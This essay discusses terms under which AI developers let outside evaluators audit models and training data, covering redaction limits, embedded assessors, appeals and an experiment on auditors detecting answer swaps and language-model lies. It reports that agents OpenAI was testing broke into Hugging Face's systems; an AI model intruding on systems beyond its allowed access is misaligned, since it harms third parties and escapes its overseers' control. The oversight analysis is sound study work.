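Both companies' terms have since changed. Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October, according to Stan. A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, was getting "employee-like access" and would publish the results of its risk assessments.

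In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for something to be removed simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

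According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the non-profit laboratory Transluce, OpenAI will see Transluce's report in advance and can request the removal of intellectual property and "other non-public information". Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Terms like these would be a serious problem in an audit of training data, because everything in a secret corpus is non-public and OpenAI could ask to remove almost any finding.

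### The terms of the Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the agents' behaviour, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an inquiry in which OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the scope and terms of the inquiry itself. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices with seven questions to answer. The visit was originally planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps in the data that the researchers had pointed out.

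The researchers could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated. Their questions also did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training. According to The Decoder, METR argues that a thorough investigation of such an incident would include running classifiers over the training data. This could show, for example, how often similar incidents had happened during training.

METR states at the start of its report that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond the cuts marked in the text. One marked cut concerns how the main model was trained and used. OpenAI also allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The researchers' private report had more than 100, so they paraphrased some of the rest.

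METR says OpenAI used its power fairly lightly. But METR also says in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that it did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. An evaluator that hopes for another invitation may soften a report before the company asks for changes, and limits on redaction cannot prevent that.

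### Why developers want to read the report first

Developers have good reasons to review a report before publication, because a secret can't be withdrawn once it is public. An auditor may not know which details are secret, and might mention a filter's cutoff as background without realising that it would reveal a valuable technique to a rival. The developer may also have promised a publisher to keep a licensing deal confidential. Anthropic says that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some, including information about training, is commercially sensitive.

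A developer's review can also catch an auditor's mistakes. In the Hugging Face inquiry, the researchers had to rely on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. One agent missed a large amount of data when drafting a chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. They also thought a word in the agents' messages was a project phase, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. An auditor of an unfamiliar corpus could make a similar mistake, such as counting a folder that the developer never used for training.

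Finally, most of these audits are voluntary, so a developer that cannot protect its secrets may refuse the next one, and the public would then learn even less.

All of this justifies letting the developer read a draft, correct errors and object to particular passages, but someone else can rule on the objections.

### Limits on the power to redact

A neutral checker could decide what the auditor may publish. The developer would mark the passages it wanted removed and give its reasons, the auditor would respond, and the checker would rule on each passage. SecureLab is a partial model from official statistics, in which the service's own staff check results from data that government bodies have supplied.

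The main drawback of using a checker is that one more person learns the secrets. Few people know enough about training data to judge whether a claim of secrecy is genuine, and somebody has to pay them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, but says pooled or government funding would be better. Such funding could also pay for checkers.

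The checker would need a closed list of grounds for redaction. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Amodei has proposed three. Anthropic could remove information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redaction would still be "a political and commercial question". Her objection is fair, because "proprietary" is a broad term.

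A list for training data could instead name the protected items, such as suppliers' names, exact proportions, filtering rules and quoted text. The developer could then have "4%" changed to "between 1% and 10%", but could not remove the finding about the pirate library. However, a list written before the audit may leave out a secret that nobody foresaw.

Auditors should also have the right to say that something is missing. The US Economic Census prints a "D" in place of a figure it withholds to protect a company. Financial auditors who cannot get the evidence they need must qualify their opinion or decline to give one. In the Hugging Face inquiry, METR negotiated the wording that described each cut. Its opening statement was meant to warn readers if OpenAI had removed something important and the two sides could not agree on how to describe it. Such a notice can itself reveal information, since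 a gap in a paragraph about books suggests where to look. Readers also still don't learn what the evidence was.

The auditor can also write two versions, a full one for the regulator and a short one for the public. American government auditing standards allow a separate report for people authorized to see sensitive material, but the public report must say that something has been left out. This approach creates a second copy of the secrets to protect, and the public must trust the regulator to act on evidence only it can read. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee may put pressure on the company, but it is part of OpenAI's governance, so it cannot replace a regulator.

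Without a deadline, a developer could block a report by reviewing it slowly. The GAO usually gives federal agencies 7 to 30 days to comment on a draft, and can publish without their comments if they do not reply. But a short deadline makes a reviewer more likely to miss a secret in a long report.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Delaying publication makes sense for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit until the company fixes it. There is less reason to delay a finding about pirated books in the training data, because attackers gain nothing from knowing about them and the developer would have to retrain the model to undo their use.

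Either side should be able to appeal. Transluce can take a dispute to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the board committee, but not to anyone outside OpenAI. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act offers a better model. It lets an accounting firm that disagrees with an official inspection report ask the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the inspectors, to review it. Appeals take time, so an AI auditor should be free to publish the undisputed parts of a report in the meantime.

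A survey of AI developers by the Future of Life Institute (2025) lists a simpler arrangement, in which the company promises in advance to reprint an independent report without redactions. That would work for a short report that contains only agreed percentages and ranges, but it would be too risky for one that discusses individual documents.

### Working inside the company or outside it

Embedded evaluators can see far more than outsiders. OpenAI says its assessors may get source code, training data and discussions with its researchers, depending on the work. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, so giving them a million documents is no better than giving them nothing.

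In practice, OpenAI's assessors have much less freedom than its employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to staff and none can read internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

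Apollo also cannot publish anything based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes. But in an audit of training data, an engineer who wanted to reveal a hidden folder might have to do so with the employer's knowledge. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so.

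Working inside the company also makes evaluators more dependent on it. Chiodo points out that auditors who have a desk at the company and go to staff drinks may find it hard to criticise people who have become friends. Edwards calls this a recipe for "cultural capture". OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who will work there and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. As a safeguard, Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

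Outside auditors have less to lose by being blunt, but without some access to the corpus they have to rely on weak statistical tests of the model. A legal right of access would let them see the data without depending on the developer's goodwill.

### When more access helps

Outsiders may also be able to make up for limited access with more testing. To measure this, Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of a model each auditor could see, from its final answer to its internal calculations. They also varied how many of the model's responses each auditor had to work with and the size of the auditor's network, as a measure of computing power.

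The auditors had to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people, detect when a developer had passed off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another, and tell whether a language model was lying. The first two tasks used small classifiers, and the third used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters.

| Task | More access to the model | More responses | Larger auditor |
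|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating unfairness | Error fell by 0.01–0.03 | Error fell by 0.04–0.10, if the auditor was large enough | Error fell by 0.02–0.10 |
| Detecting swapped answers | AUC rose by about 0.19 | Helped up to about 100 per model | Rarely helped |
| Detecting lies | AUC rose by about 0.13 with the first internal layer, then very little | AUC rose by about 0.17 without internal access and 0.06 with it | AUC rose by at most 0.035 with 3,000 responses |

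As in the statistical tests of training data, an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

More responses could replace internal access in the fairness task, because unfair treatment shows up in the model's final answers. For swapped answers, an auditor that saw only the final answers did no better than guessing, regardless of how many answers it had or how large the auditor was. In lie detection, more responses could partly replace internal access. The average AUC was 0.90 with 3,000 responses and no internal access, slightly below the 0.92 with 100 responses and one internal layer. With 3,000 responses and the internal layer, it was 0.98.

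These results are a reason to match the auditor's access to the question, and to give the most access where the developer might be cheating. They are a less reliable guide to real audits. When Goyal and colleagues tested the best-equipped lie detectors on kinds of lies absent from the detectors' training data, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

The experiments also varied the auditors' access to models but let none of them see a training corpus, so the results cannot show whether an embedded auditor would find more in a corpus than an outsider running code remotely. Researchers could test this by planting labelled documents in a corpus, as in EleutherAI's trial. They could then compare a team that can read the corpus and question the staff with a team that can only run code remotely but has a larger computing budget.
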